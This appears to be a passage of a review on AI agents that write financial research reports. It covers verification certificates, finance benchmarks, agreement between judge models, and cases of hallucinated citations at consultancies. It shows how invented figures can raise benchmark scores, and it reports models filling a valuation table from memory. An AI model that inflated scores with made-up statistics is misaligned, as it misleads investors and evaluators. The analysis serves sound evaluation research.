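Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, propose a stricter rule for agents in fields such as finance. An agent could make a payment or publish a claim only with a certificate that something other than the agent has checked. For a claim based on a filing, the certificate would show that:

- the agent was allowed to use the source and retrieved the filing
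- it used the relevant XBRL tag, with matching periods and units
- someone else can repeat the calculation
- the evidence supports the final sentence.

The certifier can approve the claim, reject it or refer it to a stronger check, such as human review. To limit the cost, the certifier would require more evidence for riskier actions.

The paper gives a formula for the share of an agent's output that gets released:

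y = 1 − g − m + u

Here *g* is the share of claims that break the rules, *m* is the share that follow them but don't get a certificate, and *u* is the share that break them but get one. Suppose an agent writes 100 claims, ten of them bad, and the certifier holds back 20 good claims and approves one bad one. Then 100 − 10 − 20 + 1 = 71 claims appear. The share of bad claims falls from 10% to 1.4%, but the report loses 20 good claims.

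Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove that every approved action follows the rules, but their proof assumes that the certifier never approves an action that breaks them. They describe their proposal as a framework, "not a completed verification stack". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds that a certificate can show that a program checked a property correctly, but not that the property was the right one to check.

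Zhu and colleagues, who built NumTrace, suggest applying the rule to individual numbers as a next step, but they haven't tested this. A program would release a number only after establishing its binding from XBRL facts and filing rules, without an answer key. Their rate of errors in which the number is right but the account is wrong is the value of *u* for a weaker certifier that compares only digits and arithmetic.

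Checkers such as VeriFin already do part of this job, but they reject some correct answers and abstain on others. Under a strict release rule, the report would omit the figure in each of these cases.

### The costs of strict rules

The clearest drawback of a whitelist is missing content, because it includes only the numbers that someone programmed the system to calculate. FinVeriQA couldn't discuss NVIDIA's margins for this reason. Full equity reports contain far more kinds of figures, and developers would have to write code for each one or let the model copy some from the text.

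False refusals are harder to quantify because none of these systems has been tested for them on company reports. The Philippine growth figure shows that an overly strict rule can flag a reasonable number. A system can also wrongly refuse an entire question. FinVeriQA has to decline requests for investment advice, and its backup keyword rules once refused a question about "share buybacks" because they matched the word "buy".

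Template text may also read badly, though there is little evidence either way. Fan and colleagues had reviewers count errors but didn't ask them to rate the writing. Their locked reports were faster to produce than freely written ones.

The most serious risk may be that reviewers trust a number because it has a citation or a mark. Solatorio warns that readers may take a mark on one number as a guarantee of the whole answer, but leaves studying how they behave to future work. FinVeriQA displays the validator's verdict with each answer, so a reader of the NVIDIA answer would have seen AMD's revenue with a pass beside it. With a narrower label, such as "number matches note N1", the reader would at least know what the code had checked.

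## Benchmarks that score the whole report

Developers often choose between report-writing systems by their benchmark scores. If a benchmark ignores wrong figures, a system that blocks them earns no points for doing so and may lose points for the content it leaves out. In some finance benchmarks, an invented figure can raise the score, while in another it can reduce the whole answer's score to zero.

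### FinRpt's eleven measures

Jin and colleagues published FinRpt at the AAAI conference in March 2026. The benchmark has 6,825 reports on companies in China's CSI 800 share index. For each company and date, an agent receives prepared data, including accounts, announcements, news and share prices, and writes a report that ends in a buy or sell rating. The scoring compares the agent's report with a reference report.

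GPT-4o, rather than analysts, wrote the reference reports. A program rejected drafts until one had a rating that matched how the share price later moved. GPT-4o then revised that draft against analysts' reports from the previous week and polished the writing.

| Measure | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Completion rate | A report in the required format |
| Accuracy | A buy or sell rating that later prices bear out |
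| ROUGE-L | The same sequences of words as the reference |
| BERTScore | A similar meaning to the reference |
| NumberRate | As many numbers as the reference |
| Financial numeric | Precise data and deep financial analysis |
| News; company, market and industry; investment; risk; writing | Relevance, insight, reasoning and style (five separate measures) |

Formulas produce the first five scores. For the other six, GPT-4o compares two reports at a time, in both orders, and a report wins only if GPT-4o picks it both times.

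"Accuracy" here means the share of ratings the system got right, not whether the reports' facts are correct. The trained system scored 55%, against 51% for GPT-4o in the same framework. The test used 100 reports, so the gap is four ratings, and tossing a coin could easily produce 55 correct ratings. The test reports also seem to share a single date, since report dates are a week apart and only one, November 5, 2024, falls in the test period.

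NumberRate counts the numbers in a report without checking whether they are correct. If the reference has 40 numbers and a report has 30, the report scores 75%, and adding ten invented numbers would raise its score to 100%. (The printed formula takes the larger of the ratio and 1, so no report could score below 100%. The published scores are lower than that, so the researchers presumably meant the smaller.) A wrong figure would also barely change a ROUGE-L score, because it changes only one word among hundreds.

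The benchmark can even penalize a correct figure. As an example of quality, the paper prints a reference report on the drinks maker Kweichow Moutai, which says that revenue in the third quarter of 2024 grew 47.54% from the previous quarter. The agent's input data included that percentage, but it compares revenue for nine months (123.12 billion yuan) with revenue for six (83.45 billion). The same data gives the six-month total as 79.52% above the first quarter's, which is enough to work out each quarter in billions of yuan:

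First quarter: 83.45 / 1.7952 = 46.49

Second quarter: 83.45 − 46.49 = 36.96

Third quarter: 123.12 − 83.45 = 39.67

Growth was therefore about 7.3%. A report that gave this figure would match the reference slightly less well than one that repeated the error.

Only the "financial numeric" measure concerns the quality of the numbers. The trained system did best on it, with 218 wins, 56 ties and 11 losses, a win rate of 86% if a tie counts as half a win. But as Jin and colleagues describe it, the judge compares two reports with each other and not with the company's accounts, so a report with precise but false figures could win.

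To validate the judge, three senior financial analysts voted on 50 pairs of reports, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 45. But in the published votes, the majority prefers report A in odd-numbered rows and report B in even-numbered rows, with only two exceptions. The last 18 rows also repeat one sequence of six vote combinations three times. Votes on randomly chosen pairs wouldn't normally show these patterns. There may be an innocent explanation, such as how the table was arranged, but the 90% agreement deserves little weight until the researchers provide one.

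### FinResearchBench and the logic tree

*FinResearchBench* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates deep research agents without using reference reports. The agents answer 70 questions of seven types, such as an analysis of one share or a summary of the day's trading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turns each report into a *logic tree* of arguments and evidence, with each piece of evidence ("orders fell 6%") below the argument it supports ("Norvane's growth will slow").

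The final score is the average of ten equally weighted dimensions. Formulas produce four of them: the width and depth of the tree, the density of information, and the length of the text under each heading. A language model grades the other six, which include professional language, consistent logic and the use of charts. The researchers list correctness and source attribution among their aims, but none of the ten dimensions measures either. A model checks whether the evidence supports each argument, but an invented figure that supports the argument will pass this check.

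Invented figures can even help. For a tree with *N* nodes, of which *E* are evidence, the information density score is

0.7 × 2(N − 5) + 0.3 × 100 × E / N,

where the researchers cap 2(N − 5) at 100. Suppose a report on Norvane has 30 nodes, 18 of them evidence. It scores 35 + 18 = 53. If the agent adds five made-up statistics, the tree has 35 nodes, 23 of them evidence, and the score rises to 42 + 19.7 = 61.7. If nothing else changes, the final score rises by 0.9 points.

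Google's Gemini agent came first with 76.60, followed by OpenAI's with 74.15 and Cashcat Pro, a product of the researchers' own company, with 70.73. On a separate set of 20 topics, expert reports scored 81.43 and Gemini about 77. The experts' lead comes entirely from charts, where they scored 100 and Gemini 46.87. Without that dimension, Gemini would lead 80.4 to 79.4. These scores are weak evidence of whose figures were right.

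The extracted tree is also fairly rough. The researchers tested the extraction on 100 reports they had generated from known trees. The similarity in node count, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged only 0.54, and the information density score depends heavily on the node count.

### FinanceGym and the future

*FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han et al., 2026) tests whether agents find the important facts and anticipate what happens next. Its benchmark, FinanceGym, has 400 questions, each with a cutoff date. Agents search a collection of more than 100 million web articles, and the search program hides everything published after the cutoff.

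Each question has a *rubric*, a list of things a good report should contain. For a question about Norvane with a cutoff in June 2025, one item might be that the company's largest customer had already cut its orders. Another might be that Norvane would lower its sales forecast, which it did in August. Language models wrote the questions and rubrics. Professional annotators reviewed 500 of them, and 411 met the researchers' standard.

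Gemini 3.5 Flash grades each of the 2,464 rubric items from 0 (not addressed) to 4 (fully grounded). A report's score is the share of available points that it earns:

(sum of the grades) / (4 × number of items).

The average question has about six items, worth about 25 points in total. A wrong figure that lowers one item from 4 to 1 takes 12 percentage points off the report's score on that question, but the report loses nothing if no item covers the figure. The judge receives evidence for each item, so it can catch some false figures, but it receives only the web addresses of the report's own citations. The top grade requires claims to be correct, specific and "grounded in plausible source evidence". A well-chosen but unread link might satisfy that last requirement.

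| System | Overall | Items before the cutoff | Items after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search | 34.1% | 50.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 33.2% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with FinanceHarness | 32.4% | 45.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with search | 31.8% | 47.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search | 25.3% | 36.1% | 8.7% |

FinanceHarness, the researchers' own harness, adds financial tools and workflows to a model. The paper reports a score of 44.9% for FinanceHarness with the newer Claude Opus 5, so its conclusion that every system scores below 40% holds only for the main comparison.

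Most of the points missing from a score of 34% probably reflect things the reports left out or failed to predict, so the score doesn't mean that two-thirds of the report is false. The averages imply that about 60% of the score depends on items from before the cutoff, so a report that covered all of those items but predicted no later events would get about 60%. The cutoff applies only to the search, so a model may remember later events from its training, but the low scores on those events suggest that this didn't help much.

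### Reports from supplied documents

Other benchmarks give the agent its source documents. In the Earnings2Insights shared task, teams wrote reports from earnings calls. *AnalystBench* (Pham, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 professional report-writing tasks that can require a model to read millions of tokens (word fragments) of text and images. It grades the reports with checklists that experts validated, and separately evaluates whether the reports are grounded in the documents.

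GPT-5.1, the best model, scored over 90% on the checklists for executive summaries but only 25% to 40% on tasks that required combining a lot of material. Expert reviewers found that the reports were grounded but often lacked quantitative precision. This is plausible, because a report can be faithful to its sources and still round too much, omit a unit or leave out the key figure.

### Finance Agent and dealbreakers

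Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) penalizes a wrong figure much more heavily. Version 2 has 927 questions like those a junior investment banking analyst might get, such as ranking large banks by their spare capital. The agents can search the web and EDGAR, read pages, look up share prices and use a calculator. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers against a list of weighted checks.

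Some checks are *dealbreakers*, facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must get right. An answer that fails one scores zero overall. Suppose an answer about Norvane is graded on four equally weighted checks and fails only the one on revenue. An ordinary rubric would give it 75%, but if revenue is a dealbreaker, it scores zero. The benchmark also tightened its rounding tolerances. In one valuation task, GPT-5.4 Nano got close to the required numbers but still scored zero on most checks.

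As of October 29, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.44%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.88% and GPT-6 Astra 53.54%. The best scores varied widely by task:

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% |
| Quantitative questions on filings | 81.8% |
| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% |
| Comparing companies' valuations | 52.0% |
| Financial modeling | 34.5% |

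Vals AI also reports how often an answer passes every check, but gives the best model's score as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. It has since replaced version 2 of the benchmark with version 2.1 and no longer tests new models on version 2, so these scores don't cover the models released in November.

The rule covers only the facts that someone chose as dealbreakers, and it works only if the reference answer is right. In one sample question, the agent had to determine whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders rebates for 2020 or 2025. An insurer owes rebates when it spends too little of its premiums on medical care. The answer was no "on a consolidated basis", and it passed every check. But it also included the facts that regulators apply the rebate rule plan by plan and that Centene recorded $294 million owed under it at the end of 2025. A reader who saw only the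 "no" would wrongly conclude that Centene owed no rebates.

### Full marks for a false report

Rubrics that reward coverage don't have this protection. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drew its rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. It sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and identified the questions that analysts repeatedly address in each type. FinDeepResearch, a benchmark from October 2025, instead uses a template that its designers set from the top down.

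One RubricAtlas question asks what gives an oil and gas producer an advantage over its competitors and whether the advantage can last. A good answer should name a capability and give a metric for it, compare that metric with a named competitor's, and state what could sustain or erode the advantage. Here is how a report on Norvane might answer the same question:

> Norvane's low production costs give it an operating margin of 24%, against 18% at Dorrick Tools. Patents protect this advantage until 2028.

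Suppose the margin is actually 14%. Norvane is then less profitable than its competitor, so the report's conclusion is backwards. The report still gets full marks because it contains all three things. A report that stated only the two correct margins would get a third of the marks.

Under the rubric, a comparison scores zero if it uses an industry average instead of a named competitor, but a comparison with a named competitor would pass even if the report invented that competitor's margin.

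Wang and colleagues deliberately define completeness as whether the analysis is present, not whether its facts or reasoning are correct, and they assess validity separately. Readers may mistake the top score of 59.5 out of 100, which one judge gave Claude Opus 5.5, for a measure of how reliable the reports are.

With real models too, the most complete reports are not always the most accurate. Xiao and colleagues ran FinanceHarness with three models on 11 tasks and had two judges grade the results from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.5 Flash got a perfect 5.00 for completeness but the lowest score for faithfulness, 3.85. The models scored lowest on the task of comparing a company's valuation with those of its competitors. The tool returned only a few competitors, and weaker models filled the table from memory. This would have raised their scores under a rubric that checked only whether the table had enough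 companies. Similarly, in the audit by Haque and colleagues, the agent with the best quality scores came third for factuality.

### Why coverage still matters

A score based only on accuracy would have the opposite problem. A report that gave Norvane's address, founding date, stock exchange and number of employees could be 100% accurate but useless to an investor. An agent could also raise its accuracy by leaving out anything difficult. The Home Depot memo, which left out the figure for comparable sales, shows how much an omission can matter.

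Coverage rubrics detect omissions. In a test on 30 reports, Wang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered one question. The average score on the affected questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other, while scores on unrelated questions hardly changed. Adding 40% more irrelevant or repeated text had no detectable effect on scores, although the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about three points.

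Drawing the rubric from many reports also seems sensible. The median analyst report covered only 54% of the questions for its type, so a rubric based on one report would miss much of what other analysts consider important. This low coverage may also mean that no report needs to cover everything. For example, an analyst writing about a takeover may have good reason to skip the industry outlook.

Longer reports scored higher for completeness, although padding didn't raise the score. Training an agent to maximize completeness will therefore probably produce longer reports, with more claims that could be wrong.

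### How often the judges agree

Language models apply most of these rubrics, so the scores depend on how consistent the judges are. The simplest measure of consistency is how often two judges agree, but this can be high by chance. Two judges that each flag 5% of reports at random will agree on more than 90% of reports, because both will pass nearly all of them.

*Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, corrects for this:

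κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna judge the same 989 reports. Both judges checked for completeness and then looked for breaches of ten validity rules. One rule covers factual and citation accuracy. Of the 9,196 answers, DeepSeek flagged 1,073 under this rule and GPT flagged 317, but they agreed on only 114 of these. Neither judge flagged the other 7,920. The observed agreement is therefore

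(114 + 7,920) / 9,196 = 87.4%.

DeepSeek flagged 11.7% of the answers and GPT 3.4%. If they had done so independently, the expected agreement would be

0.117 × 0.034 + 0.883 × 0.966 ≈ 85.7%,

and kappa is (87.4 − 85.7) / (100 − 85.7) = 0.12. The same calculation for the completeness checks gives a very different result:

| | Completeness checks | Factual and citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek said yes or flagged | 56% | 11.7% |
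| GPT said yes or flagged | 48% | 3.4% |
| Observed agreement | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 49.8% | 85.7% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The judges agreed slightly more often on factual accuracy, but almost all of that agreement came from passing the same answers. When at least one judge saw an error, both saw it in only 9% of cases. The median kappa across the ten rules was 0.16, and the highest was 0.29, for the rule on whether a reader can check the key calculations.

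The judges had only the report and no web access, so they could catch an error only if it contradicted something in the report or common knowledge. No judge could tell from the text that Norvane's margin was 14% and not 24%. Their results therefore don't show that language models can't check facts. The validity rules also use vague terms such as "overstated", whereas the completeness checks spell out what counts, and GPT had a higher reasoning setting than DeepSeek for those rules. The researchers didn't test how much each of these factors mattered.

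High agreement between the judges doesn't prove that they are right either, since two models can make the same mistake. The paper's first author, a finance graduate student, labeled 300 completeness checks without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with DeepSeek on 74% and GPT on 72%. Many of these checks were chosen because the judges had disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher. GPT also scored reports 8 points lower than DeepSeek on average, though both ranked the ten agents in much the same order, with Claude Opus 5.5 first.

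Wang and colleagues left the validity rules out of the score because the judges agreed so little. As a future step, they suggest crediting a completeness check only if the passage behind it has no established flaw. In the Norvane example, the report would then lose two of its three marks, for the capability and for the comparison, because of the false margin. But a judge that reads only the report can't establish the flaw, so the benchmark would need a checker with access to the filings, such as FinVerify, and a rule for the many claims on which the checker abstains.

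## Evidence from finance firms: surveys, published errors and supervision

Researchers can count errors in an experiment because they set the task and keep every output. Finance firms rarely publish such counts for their own work, so apart from the FinGround pilot, most evidence from practice comes from surveys and from cases that became public.

### What finance professionals believe

*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, September 2026) reports on a survey by Macabacus, a New York company that sells software for building and checking financial models and documents. Macabacus surveyed its own users, and it has an interest in the result because it sells a remedy for such errors.

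The headline also overstates the survey's finding. Macabacus' press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), reports that 62% of respondents believed such an error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past 12 months. An error that reached only the respondent's boss would count. Several respondents could also have had the same error in mind, since Macabacus has about 75,000 users at 3,000 firms, an average of 25 per firm. The release doesn't state how many users answered the survey.

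Most of the 62% apparently suspected an error rather than having seen one. According to the release, 46% thought an error had "probably" gone undetected, and Randall adds that 38% were confident that none had. If the 46% is a share of all respondents, as the release implies, only about 16% were more certain of an error. Randall treats it as a share of the 62%, which would make that group about a third of respondents. The first reading seems more likely because 16%, 46% and 38% add up to 100%.

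Even if every belief were correct, the survey wouldn't show how often errors occur. If each respondent worked on 100 documents in the year and errors were independent, an error in about 1% of the documents would be enough for 62% of respondents to have let at least one error through. If they had instead sent out memos as error-prone as those Luo and colleagues tested, about 40% of which were contaminated, two memos each would have produced a similar figure (1 − 0.6² = 64%).

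The answers about working practices are probably more reliable, since people know whether their firm has a review process. Of the respondents, 87% used AI at least weekly for models and client presentations, but only 23% had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, which include accuracy checks and a review workflow. Among the daily and weekly users, 36% worked at firms with no guardrails. Before material went to a client, 85% of respondents spent half an hour or more checking it.

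Junior staff trusted the output more than their managers did. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their work, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Randall argues that this gap makes errors more likely to be missed. It could also be mildly reassuring, because managers review the work and a sceptical reviewer is more likely to open the source.

*84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports another survey, in which 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or an outside audience. Audit findings are better evidence of errors than suspicions are. But this figure also counts executives who knew of an error rather than the errors themselves, and executives at a firm that never audits its AI output would have no such findings to report.

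### Invented references in consultancy reports

The best-documented cases come from reports by the four largest accounting and consulting firms. None of these reports analyzed a company for investors, but they show that invented references can get through review at large professional firms.

| Report | What was wrong | Who found it | The firm's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia on welfare compliance, July 2025 | Papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment | A researcher | Disclosed its use of AI, revised the report and paid a partial refund |
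| Deloitte Canada on health care staffing, May 2025 | Made-up papers, some credited to real researchers | The *Independent*, a local news outlet | Promised corrections and stood by its recommendations |
| KPMG on AI agents, October 2025 | Fabricated or garbled citations and untrue claims about named organizations | Several of those organizations, and GPTZero | Withdrew the report |
| PwC Middle East, at least four reports, 2024 to 2026 | Fabricated citations and claims | GPTZero | Said that it has quality control processes |

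Governments paid for both of Deloitte's reports, about $290,000 for the Australian one and nearly $1.6 million for the Canadian one, according to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. In Australia, the firm admitted using a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. In Canada, it said AI hadn't written the report and had only supported "a small number of research citations".

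Deloitte said in both cases that the errors didn't affect the findings. That may be true of the recommendations, which could be sensible even without the papers. But the *Independent* found that the Canadian report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from papers that don't exist. If so, correcting the reference list doesn't supply the evidence those conclusions lack.

The KPMG report is the closest to a company analysis, because it made claims about what named organizations were doing. Constantin (2026) wrote in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that KPMG withdrew the report after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue. Sherman (2026) noted in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* that the report, which was about AI agents, had 45 citations. It had been out for about eight months, and an investor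 who read it in that time could have formed a false belief about how a listed bank operates.

PwC's reports were marketing material meant to show the firm's expertise, and the firm hasn't explained how the errors got in. (Another team at PwC wrote the citation study that tested 14 models.) TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports that GPTZero has documented similar problems at all four firms, including EY, within 12 months.

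GPTZero sells tools that detect AI-written text, so it gains publicity from every case it finds. Anyone can search for a cited paper and discover that it doesn't exist, but it's much harder to prove that a language model invented it, so GPTZero's incentive matters more for the second claim. GPTZero does seem to apply some caution, since it left out of its count some faulty references that didn't meet its standard for a hallucination. The cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many reports passed the same checks.

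### No confirmed case in investment research

No broker or fund manager appears to have publicly confirmed that AI put a false figure into its published research. The nearest case comes from China, where *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), an article in the Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), describes a report on the property sector from the broker Founder Securities. The report said that China's cabinet, the State Council, had set out new housing measures at a meeting on June 7, 2026. The newspaper found the same wording on the government's website, in the record of a meeting on June 7, 2024. The cabinet didn't meet on June 7, 2026, and its meeting two days earlier had nothing to do with property.

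This is a binding error that involves text rather than numbers, because accurate content was attached to the wrong period. People in the industry told the newspaper that it looked like an AI hallucination, possibly because a tool had picked up a web page with the date already altered, but nobody has established the cause. A hurried analyst could make the same mistake by finding an old page dated "June 7" and assuming it was from this year.

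Founder hadn't replied to questions when the 21st Century Business Herald published its story. The report had also disappeared from two of the main Chinese data services, according to 方正证券资讯's (2026) repost of the story, *错把旧闻当新政！方正证券研报“大乌龙” 敲响AI投研合规警钟*.

There is firmer evidence that such errors happen, though without names. In October 2026, the Securities Association of China sent brokers a report on their research business in 2025. According to 人民财讯's news agency item *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* (2026), the report stated that some analysts had used false, unverified AI-generated content in public. That could have been in a talk or an interview, so it doesn't confirm an error in a written report.

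The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Banks send most of their research only to clients, and a client who spots a wrong figure will probably email the analyst, who can then correct it without mentioning how the error occurred. The consultancies' reports were on public websites, where a reader with no business relationship to protect could check them.

### Analysts' forecasts after FactSet added AI

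*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies reports that US analysts published between January 2022 and October 2024. The final sample includes 413 teams at 21 brokerages and has 46,853 observations, each pairing a report with a company it covers.

The study depends on an event in December 2023, when the data provider FactSet launched Mercury, an AI platform that lets analysts query its databases in ordinary language and produce charts. Subscribers paid nothing extra for it. The researchers couldn't see who used Mercury, so they looked for reports that cited FactSet as a source and compared how these changed with how other reports changed:

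effect = (FactSet reports after − FactSet reports before) − (other reports after − other reports before).

The second bracket removes trends that affected everyone, such as the spread of ChatGPT. FactSet reports went from about 19 distinct sources to 24, while other reports hardly changed. After the researchers adjusted for the analyst, the date of the report, and what was happening at each company and brokerage in a given year, the increase was 4.9 sources, or 26%.

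The reports also covered more topics and appeared sooner after earnings announcements, but their earnings forecasts got worse. The researchers measured each forecast against those of other analysts covering the same company over the previous 90 days:

accuracy = (median error of all the analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of the errors.

This measure fell by 0.157. Suppose the median error on Norvane's earnings per share is 10 cents, the standard deviation is 4 cents, and one analyst is off by 8 cents. The analyst's accuracy is 0.5, and a fall of 0.157 would increase the error to about 8.6 cents, a small loss on any one forecast. In an earlier version of the paper, Xue and colleagues reported a much larger effect, a 59% rise in forecast errors, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and the measure.

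The loss was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues conclude that AI gave analysts more material than they had time to check and weigh. To test this, they trained a program to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The program's accuracy didn't fall after Mercury arrived, which suggests the information was still good and the analysts were overstretched.

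This supports their explanation, but it doesn't rule out false figures in the reports. The program used counts of positive and negative signals rather than the reports' individual figures, and it took accounts and forecasts from separate databases. If an analyst's text overstated Norvane's revenue by 10%, the count of positive signals might not change. Nobody in the study compared the reports' statements with company filings.

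The measure of AI use is also rough. A report that cites FactSet may have taken only a share price from it. According to the paper, FactSet's preview program for AI products had just over 50 clients at the end of its 2024 fiscal year, shortly before the sample ends. The 21 brokerages could all have been among them, but some probably weren't. Analysts who didn't cite FactSet may have used ChatGPT. The researchers argue that such misclassification makes the measured effects too small. That is right if the misclassification is roughly random, but it may not be, because the share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled after the launch and the new users came disproportionately from smaller brokerages.

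The researchers found no similar change among reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ, three rival data providers. FactSet reports also began to score higher on software that detects AI writing. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that access to AI changed analysts' work, and that busy analysts forecast less well with it. It does not estimate how many of the analysts' figures were wrong.

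### Who answers for a wrong figure

In the United States, the broker that publishes a research report is responsible for it, regardless of what software drafted it. The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification requires the analyst to certify that the report accurately reflects their personal views and to disclose whether their pay was tied to those views. The rule targets dishonest recommendations, so an analyst who believes in a "buy" rating can sign the certification even if the report misstates last quarter's revenue.

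FINRA's rules apply more directly to the figures in a report. Rule 2241 requires brokers to have written procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the purported facts in their research are based on reliable information. Rule 2210 prohibits false or misleading statements and requires a qualified supervisor to approve a report before it goes to retail investors. Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their staff's work. A single wrong number doesn't automatically violate Rule 2241, because the rule concerns the firm's procedures. But a firm that published an agent's figures without anyone opening the sources would have trouble showing that its procedures were reasonable.

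FINRA confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including tools bought from a vendor. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA warns about hallucinations and about agents whose many steps make a result hard to trace. It suggests, without creating new rules, that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people review the output.

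The SEC has no rule on the accuracy of AI-written research. The proposed rule on predictive data analytics that it withdrew in June 2025 concerned conflicts of interest. In its examination priorities for fiscal 2026, it said examiners would look at whether firms make accurate claims about AI and supervise its use adequately.

These research rules apply to brokers. They generally don't cover a fund manager's internal memos, although an investment adviser still owes its clients a duty of care. A software company that sells a report-writing agent isn't normally a broker, so the duty stays with the firm that uses the agent. In practice, it falls to the person who signs off on the draft, who may be as short of time as the analysts whose forecasts got worse.

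Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation and its technical standards, anyone who produces investment recommendations must separate facts from opinions and estimates, indicate all material sources, and say when a source may be unreliable. A report full of placeholder citations would probably breach these rules even if every number were right. The European Securities and Markets Authority stated in May 2024, in guidance on services to retail investors, that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

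An October report by China's industry association found that brokers generally hadn't set limits on how analysts may use AI in research. According to 人民财讯, the report recommended internal checks on AI output and a ban on analysts using unverified data or conclusions directly. These recommendations read more like guidance than a formal rule with penalties.

The EU's AI Act does not appear to treat ordinary equity research as high-risk, although some papers on AI in finance assume it does. The Act's list of high-risk uses has two entries specific to finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An agent that advises investors to buy or sell Norvane's shares does neither. The duties for listed uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028,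 but neither date applies to a report on a company's shares.

Firms might also fall under a lesser duty in the Act, to disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It's unclear whether a share recommendation on an open website would count. Even if it does, the firm does not have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.
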